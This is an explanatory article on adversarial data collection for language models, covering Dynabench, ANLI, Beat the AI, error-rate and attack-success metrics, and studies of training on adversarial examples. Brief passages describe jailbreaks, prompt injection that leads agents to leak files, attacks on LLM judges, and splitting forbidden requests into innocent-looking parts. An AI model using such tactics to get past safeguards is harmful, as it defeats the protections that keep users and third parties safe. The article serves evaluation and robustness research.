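# Adversarial Data Collection and the Robustness of Large Language Models

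## What adversarial data collection is

Adversarial data collection is a way of building datasets for machine learning. People or programs look for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, check that those inputs are fair, and use them to train or test the next model. The method grew out of work on natural language processing systems that answered questions about a short text. Developers now apply versions of it to chat models and to AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

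An invented passage reads, "Marta Lindqvist designed the Orla footbridge, which the town opened in 1931. Pieter Haas designed the railway bridge that opened in 1913." A person asked "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1931?" answers Lindqvist. A model that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question answers Haas, because his sentence contains six of the question's words and hers contains five.

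### Shortcuts and annotation artefacts

Word matching is a poor way to read, but it gets many questions right because people who write questions about a passage tend to borrow its wording. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around.

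Ordinary test data could not have exposed that rule. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern from how the data was created appears in both, and a model that relies on the pattern does not score lower on the test.

Accidental patterns in text datasets often come from the people who wrote the examples. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written one hypothesis of each kind for every premise and had fallen into habits. They added "not" or "nobody" to make a contradiction, and replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to make a hypothesis that followed. Gururangan and colleagues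 call these patterns annotation artefacts. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset of this type, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on the whole test set, with 93.4% on the examples this classifier labelled correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

Having a language model write the examples does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that never see the premise also do well on inference data written by language models. It adds that a classifier trained on one model's writing works better on other models' writing than on the human-written set, so the models' writing seems to share patterns.

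Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built a test that targeted word matching. Their program took a question about a Wikipedia paragraph, changed a name, number or adjective so that the question was about something else, and turned the result into a statement with a made-up answer. For a question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the statement added to the end of the paragraph was about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The four models studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points when Jia and Liang added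 one such sentence, chosen at random.

Models have become much better at reading since then, but researchers can still produce the same mechanism on demand. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), they planted a signal that agreed with the right answer throughout training, then changed the test so that it no longer did. In one case, a model that writes out its reasoning step by step scored 7.0% on the altered test and gave the planted signal as its answer on 92.7% of the examples.

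Shortcuts have become harder to tell from clever inferences. The older test for shortcuts hides part of the input and checks whether the model still succeeds. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, point out that a strong model shown only the choices "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can" may pick the can because it is the only drink, or may work out that the missing question was about recycling. They count an item as flawed only if models answer it from the choices alone and also fail to reconstruct the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also concludes, from models' reasoning traces, that success on a partial input is weak evidence of a flaw by itself.

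### The collection cycle

The usual remedy is to let people hunt for failures with the model in front of them. The best-documented version is Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, launched with four tasks: textual inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. One round goes like this:

1. An annotator receives a passage, or some other starting point, and writes an example that the model ought to get wrong.
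2. The platform runs the live model on the example and shows the annotator its answer at once.
3. If the model's answer differs from the annotator's, the platform records a possible failure. For question answering "differs" means that the two answers share too few words.
4. Other people look at the example and decide whether the annotator's answer is right.
5. Developers retrain the model on its old data plus the new examples.
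6. Annotators start again on the retrained model.

The fourth step matters because the easiest way to "fool" a model is to ask a bad question. Any model can appear to fail on a vague question, or one with two correct answers, without this revealing a weakness in the model. Projects differ in how strict they are. *Beat the AI* (2020), a reading-comprehension dataset, accepted a question if at least one of three further people gave the original answer. It used this lenient rule because stronger models push annotators towards questions that people find hard too. Some projects also tie pay to the check. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), crowd workers earned a bonus for each example that a separate group confirmed as a real failure. The automatic verdict in the third step can also be wrong. Annotators who worked with Dynabench for *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension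 tasks* (2022) found failures that the platform missed and correct answers that it marked as failures.

Kiela and colleagues estimated that a validated adversarial inference example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an ordinary one. They expected the cost to rise as models improved and more attempts failed.

Collection is static if the target model stays fixed and dynamic if developers retrain it and annotators attack it again. An early experiment by Jia and Liang shows why one round may not be enough. They retrained a model on paragraphs with their distracting sentences added, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. Then they altered the attack slightly, putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and using a different set of fake answers. Under this attack, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model 34.3. The retrained model had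 apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence.

In each of the four rounds of Dynabench's hate-speech task, trained analysts attacked a newly retrained model. The model's error rate fell over the rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests separate from the analysts' data. Without a separate test, a falling error rate could simply mean that the annotators had run out of ideas. Kiela and colleagues also warn that progress can become cyclical, with later models forgetting what earlier rounds had taught them, and recommend testing on every past round as well as the newest.

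Some projects use adversarial filtering instead of asking people to write new examples. A program starts with a pool of candidates and keeps those that models get wrong. Potts's lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, give the example of SWAG, a 2018 dataset in which a model must choose the most likely next event in a scene. A language model generated many more wrong endings than the dataset needed. Classifiers then learned to tell real endings from generated ones by style, and the program repeatedly replaced the generated endings they spotted easily with harder ones, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People still chose correctly 88% of the time. Within months BERT, a new language model from Google, scored 86%, and the group that built SWAG had to repeat the process with stronger models to produce a successor, HellaSwag.

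Filtering costs less than paying writers, but it can only select items already in the pool, and it tends to keep wrongly labelled ones. It can also create artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a clue to them.

The last distinction is between training on the collected examples and testing on them, which need separate justification. In his keynote abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University grants that such data can be quite useful for training and for finding out where a model fails, but he thinks it is close to useless as a fixed benchmark for ranking future models. Searching for failures distorts the mix of phenomena, so the test no longer represents the task. The test also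 penalises whichever systems most resemble the model that annotators were attacking, since it consists of that model's mistakes. This second problem is hard to avoid. Kiela and colleagues suggest collecting examples against several different models, which dilutes the bias, but they concede that nobody can include models that do not exist yet. Training only on adversarial examples can also hurt performance on ordinary ones, though this problem is milder, and the usual answer is to mix the two.

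### Two rates

The standard measure for human collection is the validated model error rate (vMER), which is the number of examples that fooled the model and passed validation, divided by the number that annotators submitted.

vMER = V / N

Suppose annotators write 50 questions. The model's answer differs from theirs on 20, and validators confirm that the model is wrong on 14 of those. The vMER is 14/50, or 28%. Without validation, the error rate would have been 40%.

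Dynabench's first four tasks had rates between 33% and 44%, but Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing these with one another, because the interfaces and target models differed. The rate depends just as much on the attackers. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team made up largely of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas won the 2022 workshop's contest with a rate of 62%, after systematically working out which kinds of question were likely to succeed. A vMER therefore measures the model and the annotators together, and a high one reflects well on the annotators and poorly on the model.

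For attacks on chat models the usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. The typical attack is a jailbreak, a user's input meant to make a model give help that it is trained to refuse. In symbols the rate looks just as simple:

ASR = S / A

Here S is the number of successes and A is the number of things attacked. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Suppose a tester has 10 harmful requests and tries each one 5 times. Six of the 50 attempts succeed, covering 4 of the 10 requests. The ASR is 6/50, or 12%, if the tester counts attempts, and 4/10, or 40%, if the tester counts requests.

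Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly this can mislead. They find that published rates usually count requests (the attacker's goals) despite the name, and that papers vary in how many tries they allow for each request. If a single try works with probability p, then at least one of k tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. One well-known paper allowed its own method 392 samples and the rival method only one. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation, which had asked Llama 2 7B Chat each prompt once and reported a 31% success rate. Without using a jailbreak, they sampled 50 answers to each prompt at a high-randomness setting and reached 83%.

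A person or an automated system must also judge what counts as a success. If attacks on two models each succeed 50% of the time, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each model can still give success rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. This happens when its errors lean towards "harmful" on the first model and "harmless" on the second.

### From question answering to large language models

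Jia and Liang introduced their distracting sentences in 2017, and Dynabench followed in 2021. In 2022, *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues) opened the platform to anyone who could write a short configuration file, and the DADC Workshop met in Seattle that July. In the workshop's contest, described in *The DADC Shared Task* (DADC Workshop, 2022), teams in one track submitted 100 questions to fool a model, while those in another submitted 10,000 training examples to improve one. Max Bartolo, a workshop organiser and first author on *Beat the AI*, gave a talk in April 2024 that the University of Edinburgh announced as *Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection and LLMs* (2024). According to the abstract, models trained on such data are more robust and considerably harder for people to fool, but each example costs more than an ordinary one. Machine-generated examples or suggestions could reduce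 that cost, the abstract adds. Bartolo also planned to discuss how the ideas might apply to large language models.

*Controllable AI* (2026) outlines the three main stages of training such models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, which mostly shapes how it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward may come from a program that runs a test, or from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer.

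Adversarial examples can enter at any of these points. In pretraining, the nearest equivalent is to mix in unsafe text marked as unsafe. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with ordinary sampling, models were most robust when such text was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning most resembles Dynabench, since developers can pair a prompt that fooled the model with the response it should have given. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompt and a way to score the model's response. That suits safety work because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, properties like harmlessness and tone are hard to specify with one correct response.

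According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If a prompt defeats the model every time, there is no successful attempt to reward, so the most useful adversarial prompts at this stage are probably those the model sometimes handles well. For prompts the model always fails, developers would need demonstrations first.

The "dynamic" part still applies, because production teams rarely run this pipeline only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them repeatedly updating preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

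### What general-purpose models changed

Much else carries over less well to language models. Kiela and colleagues confined Dynabench to tasks whose answer is a label or a stretch of text copied from the passage, because errors on these tasks are fairly easy to identify. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is no longer true with language models. An image classifier that labels a cat as guacamole is wrong, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a chat model that writes four paragraphs about household chemicals has done something harmful.

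So validation, the step that kept invalid examples out of the older datasets, gets much harder. Evaluators commonly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Some judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, including useless answers. An attack on the target model may also make the judge give the wrong verdict. A developer could even build the judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect safety score. The prompts can also be invalid, as reading-comprehension questions can. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" prompts about political activity in the evaluation they re-examined. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

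The attackers also differ. Dynabench annotators wanted a bonus or a place on the leaderboard and followed rules about valid questions, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a crime, or wants to turn a company's assistant against it, follows no rules. Earlier research on image classifiers limited the attacker to tiny changes in the pixels, an artificial limit that let researchers compare defences. An attacker can send a language model almost any text, over as many turns as they like. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found worse failures than automated search did.

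One objection the paper takes seriously is that the field has only moved from toy problems to the real one, which was always this messy. Another is that jailbreaks are in one way simpler than misclassified images, because a model only has to never produce certain content, whatever the context. The paper replies that an attacker can split a forbidden request into parts that look innocent, so even "never" is hard to define or test. This reply seems right, though it applies much less to a request whose harm lies in a single specific answer.

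An agent reads emails and web pages and can send messages or run programs, which exposes it to prompt injection, text meant to make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. Success can be easier to establish than with a jailbreak because testers can check, for example, whether the agent forwarded a confidential file. But testers must first build the mailbox, files and tools, and Rando and colleagues note that the setups with the most exact scoring are simulations and are expensive to extend to new tasks.

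## Reading comprehension and textual inference

A model trained on adversarial examples usually does better on other adversarial examples. It is harder to establish whether the model also gets better at the task itself, and two experiments from 2021 had seemingly opposite results. In one, researchers randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool, and the adversarial questions mostly made worse training data. In the other, researchers collected examples over 20 rounds, and the adversarial ones made better training data.

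Both experiments used older models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT), each fine-tuned for a single task and unable to hold a conversation.

### What a model learns from questions it failed

For *Beat the AI*, workers wrote new questions in the style of SQuAD, a popular dataset in which the answer is always a span of text from a Wikipedia passage. If the model's answer had an F1 score above 40% when compared with the worker's, the model won and the worker had to try again. The threshold was low so that "New York City" would count as a match for "New York".

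The team ran this exercise once each against BiDAF (a 2017 model without BERT's pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa, keeping the target model fixed during each run. Each run produced 12,000 questions, 10,000 of them for training, and the project cost about $27,000. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Human F1 also fell, from 78.5 on the test questions aimed at BiDAF to 73.7 on those aimed at RoBERTa.

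Validators could not reproduce the writer's answer to 12% of the questions aimed at BiDAF and 17% of those aimed at RoBERTa. The team removed these questions from the validation and test sets. It only spot-checked each worker's training questions, so the training set probably contains a similar share of doubtful items.

The new questions relied less on word matching than SQuAD's. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. Questions aimed at the stronger models more often needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

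To see what such questions are worth as training data, the team trained models on 10,000 questions of one kind at a time. The ordinary SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP | Aimed at BiDAF | Aimed at BERT | Aimed at RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
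| Aimed at BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Aimed at BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Aimed at RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The most encouraging results are in the last column. Training RoBERTa on questions aimed at it raised its score on that kind of question from 22.1 to 41.0, and training it on questions aimed at BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised the score almost as much. This suggests that the questions capture more than one model's particular weaknesses, and that a dataset can stay useful for training after the model it targeted is obsolete.

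The first column shows that models trained on questions written to fool a stronger model did worse on ordinary SQuAD questions. Scores on NaturalQuestions, which was not collected adversarially, follow the same pattern, although there training on questions written to fool BiDAF still worked better than training on ordinary ones. The large gain on DROP is weaker evidence of general improvement than it looks, because DROP was also collected with BiDAF in the loop.

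Mixing the adversarial questions with the original SQuAD data prevented most of the drop in SQuAD scores. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD when trained on all of SQuAD, and 86.5 when the team added the questions written to fool RoBERTa to the training data.

Some of the apparent gain from adversarial training arises because workers wrote the test questions to fool one particular copy of RoBERTa. That copy had an F1 of 5.9 on those questions. New copies trained on the same SQuAD data, with only the random seed changed, averaged 26.7. Adding the adversarial training questions raised the score to 45.9. About half the increase from 5.9 therefore required no new data, so a fair estimate of the gain from adversarial training starts from 26.7.

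BiDAF learned almost nothing from adversarially collected questions, which suggests that a model needs some initial ability before its failures are useful training data. When trained only on questions written to fool it, BiDAF did slightly worse on such questions than it did after ordinary training, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

### Retraining between rounds

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the textual inference dataset *Adversarial NLI*, usually called ANLI, over three rounds. They retrained their target models during collection, which *Beat the AI* did not do.

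A worker received a passage and one of the three inference labels, and wrote a hypothesis to match the label. The worker saw the probability the model gave each label, and kept trying until the model predicted the wrong one or the attempts ran out. In one example, the passage defines melee weapons as those used hand to hand, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. This hypothesis contradicts the passage but shares many words with it, and the model labeled it as following from the passage.

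The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, a similar non-adversarial dataset. In the second round, workers faced a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each turn so they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. These models had also been trained on the first round's data and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For the third round, Nie and colleagues added the second round's data to the training set and took passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles as well as Wikipedia.

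If a hypothesis fooled the model, two other workers labelled it. A third broke ties, and the team discarded the example if the writer and the checkers still disagreed. Confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, then rose to 8.6% in the third, which added new kinds of passage (6.9% on Wikipedia alone). The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

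Hypotheses that failed to fool the model went into the training set unchecked, and they make up most of its 162,865 examples. Nie and colleagues compared training on equal amounts of these and of checked hypotheses that had fooled the model. The checked hypotheses were far more useful, and in later rounds training on the unchecked ones gave scores no better than guessing.

BERT's accuracy shows best what each round added, since RoBERTa was itself the target in the second and third rounds. Guessing would give 33%.

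| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 |
| With rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 |

In ANLI, each round's training data helped a lot with that round's test but only a little with the next. Adding the second round's examples raised BERT's score by 12.6 points on the second test and by 4.1 points on the third, where it only reached the level of guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary tests barely changed. These gains seem to come more from learning to handle each round's kinds of examples than from a general skill that carries over to the next round.

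More ordinary training data does not improve accuracy on ANLI as much as adversarial data does. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on two sets of the same size, one entirely ordinary and one with part of the ordinary data replaced by ANLI. The replacement raised accuracy on ANLI's third-round development set from 27.1% to 42.0% and changed accuracy on SNLI by no more than a quarter of a point. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that 600,000 extra training pairs from MNLI and FEVER added only 0.6 points on ANLI.

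Part of RoBERTa's improvement from training on ANLI may come from learning habits of phrasing in the hypotheses. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second round's test and 44.4% on the third's, while a version that saw only the hypotheses, in training and in testing, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are so hard that reading the passage hardly helps. But the hypothesis-only version had scored about 30% on both tests before it trained on ANLI, so it improved a good deal without reading any passage.

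Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on two tests from outside the project, from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It changed the scores on negation, word overlap and spelling errors by less than a point. The workers who wrote ANLI's examples often tried to fool models with numbers, which appear in 38% of a sample from the first round. Outside ANLI, the model improved mainly on the kinds of problem these workers had happened to use.

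### A randomised comparison

In these early projects, different workers wrote the adversarial and the ordinary questions, often years apart and for different pay. Any of these differences could account for a difference between the models trained on the two sets. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed the problem by randomly assigning workers to write one kind of question or the other.

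The study took seven months and about $50,000, and 741 people wrote questions for it. One group tried to fool BERT, a second tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. All three saw the same passages, the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions on each for a base pay of $0.75. Workers in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of that writer's checked questions were wrong.

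Kaushik and colleagues drew on more than 150,000 questions to build training sets that differed only in their questions. For each passage, they counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model. If three had, they put those three in the first set, three of the five chosen at random in the second, and three ordinary questions chosen at random in the third. The sets built around BERT had about 11,300 questions each. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set, ten times each.

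They tested the results on the three sets from *Beat the AI* and on twelve datasets from a 2019 competition, which cover material such as biomedical articles, news, textbooks and trivia. For the training sets built around BERT, the table gives the share of answers that matched exactly, as simple means of the paper's scores, taken separately over the three sets and the twelve.

| Model | Training questions | *Beat the AI* (3 sets) | Other datasets (12) |
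|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, at random | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Adversarial, successes only | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, at random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial, successes only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial, at random | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial, successes only | 20.6 | 29.5 |

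On the adversarial sets, RoBERTa gained about nine points from adversarial training. The other two models gained less, and only when trained on a random selection of adversarial questions. On the twelve varied datasets, every model scored higher after training on ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions than with successful adversarial questions on nine of the twelve, and by more than ten points on six. On the biomedical set, it scored 35.1 after ordinary training and 23.5 after training on the successful adversarial questions.

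Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the process of trying to fool a model matters more than whether the attempt succeeds. That fits the *Beat the AI* column, where randomly selected questions did as well as the successful ones or better. In the last column, though, most of the harm came from selecting the successful questions. RoBERTa lost 1.3 points when the questions came from people trying to fool a model, and another 4.6 when the researchers kept only the questions that succeeded.

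Bad questions are probably part of the reason. The bonus depended only on the model's answer, and most questions were never checked, so a confused question could earn the bonus and enter the training set. One of the successful examples in the paper is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which combines two questions. The random selection would contain fewer questions like this.

The adversarial questions also asked about different things. Of about 1,100 development questions from each group, 148 by ordinary writers began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of those that BERT answered incorrectly. Workers probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and names and stopped asking about them. That is sensible for someone paid per model failure, but the resulting training data contains fewer of the questions people ordinarily ask.

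The one clear exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 24.4 after ordinary training and 34.1 after training on the successful attacks. DROP is itself adversarial and requires a lot of arithmetic, and the workers attacking BERT had written more numerical questions than the ordinary group. As with ANLI, training on attacks helped where they happened to overlap with the test.

The effect was weaker when the new questions were combined with other data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve datasets when trained on the study's original 23,100 questions, 47.7 when ordinary questions were added, and 47.0 when randomly chosen adversarial questions were added. Adding only the adversarial questions that had fooled the model lowered the average to 42.2. Adversarial questions were therefore close to harmless as a supplement unless they were selected for fooling the model, but they cost more than ordinary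 questions and gave no better results outside adversarial tests.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

These results all came from a single round of collection against fixed models, but the case for dynamic collection depends on what happens over many rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of continuing the rounds. Collecting data for years was not feasible, so they shrank the task by using only ten paragraphs from old books as premises.

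Workers wrote hypotheses about these paragraphs, and the model had to say whether each one followed. The team ran three versions in parallel, with separate workers:

- In the first, workers saw no model.
- In the second, they faced a RoBERTa model that never changed.
- In the third, they faced the same model at the start, but the team retrained it after every round on everything collected so far.

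Each version ran for 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses, and each round took about a day. A worker wrote ten hypotheses about one paragraph, and earned a bonus only if a hypothesis fooled the model and other workers then confirmed the label. At least three people labelled every example. The team kept an example if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more people had labelled it. This left about 7,000 examples in each version.

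The test had to be independent of all three. Three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop. They aimed for difficult and varied examples but did not try to fool a model. After the team removed 21 unclear hypotheses, crowd workers labelled these correctly 93.2% of the time.

The model trained on ordinary data led for the first four rounds and then levelled off, while the models trained on dynamic and fixed-target adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the dynamic model made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary one. The best dynamic model scored 84.4%, which implies a score of about 79% for the ordinary model. The fixed-target model scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

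The collected hypotheses suggest why. Against the fixed model, workers succeeded about as often in the last round as in the first, so they had no reason to change their approach. Against the retrained model, their success rate fell and their sentences became steadily more complex. The dynamic data had the largest vocabulary and the fewest near-repeats. It was also harder to classify using shortcuts, as a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on it, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data.

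A dynamic adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value in the long run, because adding ordinary data had stopped helping. Part of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa, but when they trained ALBERT on the same examples, it also scored higher with dynamic data (85.8%) than with ordinary data (83.1%), making 16% fewer errors.

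The experiment used only ten paragraphs as premises, which made it feasible but limits its conclusions. By the end, each paragraph had nearly 700 training examples. ANLI has about 15 per passage, and would need more than seven million in total to match that density. No realistic budget could cover thousands of texts this thoroughly, but with ten the experiment can show what happens when collection nears exhaustion. It supports the claim that people trying to fool an improving model cover more of what can be asked about a text than people working without one.

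This result does not show that the model got better at reading other texts, because every test hypothesis was about a paragraph it had trained on hundreds of times. It could have learned a lot about Michael Faraday's family, the subject of one paragraph, without learning much about inference. Wallace and colleagues checked this with a part of MNLI that contains kinds of text missing from its training data, and with HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on matching words. On both tests, all three versions of the model scored about the same as the original had before the new training.

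### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Kaushik and colleagues and by Wallace and colleagues disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that ordinary data was better than adversarial data at first. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and in Wallace and colleagues' study the adversarial data had not yet overtaken the ordinary data after four.

The number of rounds is partly a proxy for how thoroughly the examples cover each text. Kaushik and colleagues had more training examples than Wallace and colleagues' final total, but their BERT sets covered about 3,400 passages with about three questions each. Wallace and colleagues had 55 hypotheses per paragraph after a single round. Several hundred adversarial questions about a passage probably give a much fuller and less skewed sample of the possible questions than a few do.

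In the 20-round study, data collected against a fixed target also beat ordinary data by the end, so continued collection helped even without retraining the target. Retraining it added to the benefit. The two studies also had different bonus rules. Workers in the 20-round study gained nothing from writing a bad question, and their questions had to pass a stricter check before entering the training set. Neither study varied the checking, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the stricter check explains.

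The results depend most on the choice of test set. Kaushik and colleagues tested on new texts from new sources and found that training on adversarial data hurt performance. Wallace and colleagues found that it helped on new hypotheses about familiar texts, but not on other datasets. It is not yet clear whether 20 rounds of adversarial collection over thousands of passages would help on unfamiliar material. The ten-paragraph result makes that plausible, but the flat scores on MNLI and HANS are a reason for doubt.

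The evidence for dynamic adversarial collection is good when the test resembles the training material. It therefore supports the method for developers who know which documents their system will read and can afford to collect data on them repeatedly. There is much less evidence that the method improves reading comprehension in general. The expense of repeated human rounds is also one reason researchers turned to machine-written substitutes.

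### What scale has and has not fixed

Language models have since grown much larger without training specifically on these datasets, so testing them could help show how much of the problem was due to weak models. However, there is little evidence from the largest models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, noted that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported a score on an inference benchmark. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, still describe such scores as scarce, because developers have moved to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

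In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models (pretrained but not trained to follow instructions) on the third round of ANLI. Most did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with a few. Accuracy rose with size across the three Llama 3.1 models (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), but even the largest stayed below 70%. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some ordinary inference datasets. The researchers found no convincing evidence that test examples in the pretraining data had inflated the scores.

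The most recent figures for both datasets come from Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They tested six open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters, first with no examples in the prompt and then with varying numbers. They report F1 for *Beat the AI* and F1 averaged over the three labels for ANLI's third round.

| Model | *Beat the AI*, no examples | *Beat the AI*, best with examples | ANLI round 3, no examples | ANLI round 3, best with examples |
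|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 56.4 | 67.9 | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.4 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 38.4 | 59.5 | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 44.0 | 58.0 | 45.5 | 50.4 |

The "best" columns slightly overstate the models' performance, because Perez and colleagues picked the best of several prompt designs after seeing the scores. Even so, none of the six models reaches the human validators' scores of 74 to 79 on *Beat the AI*. They score about the same as the 2020 RoBERTa, which averaged 64 over the three test sets after training on SQuAD and all the adversarial questions. The newer models are many times larger but had at most a few dozen examples to learn from.

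Some of the low scores on *Beat the AI* without examples may be due mostly to answer length rather than poor reading comprehension, because F1 penalises a correct answer with too many words. Phi-4 gained almost 24 points from 51 very short examples, which showed it how brief an answer should be but are very unlikely to have taught it to understand the passages.

The effect of scale is clearer on ANLI. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third round after training on more than 160,000 ANLI examples, while the three larger models in the table scored well above that without training on any. Greater size helped these models more than adversarial training had helped RoBERTa. The two measures are not identical, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

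By 2024, scaling up models had not closed the gap between their scores on ordinary and adversarial tests. These models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest ones may well score much higher.

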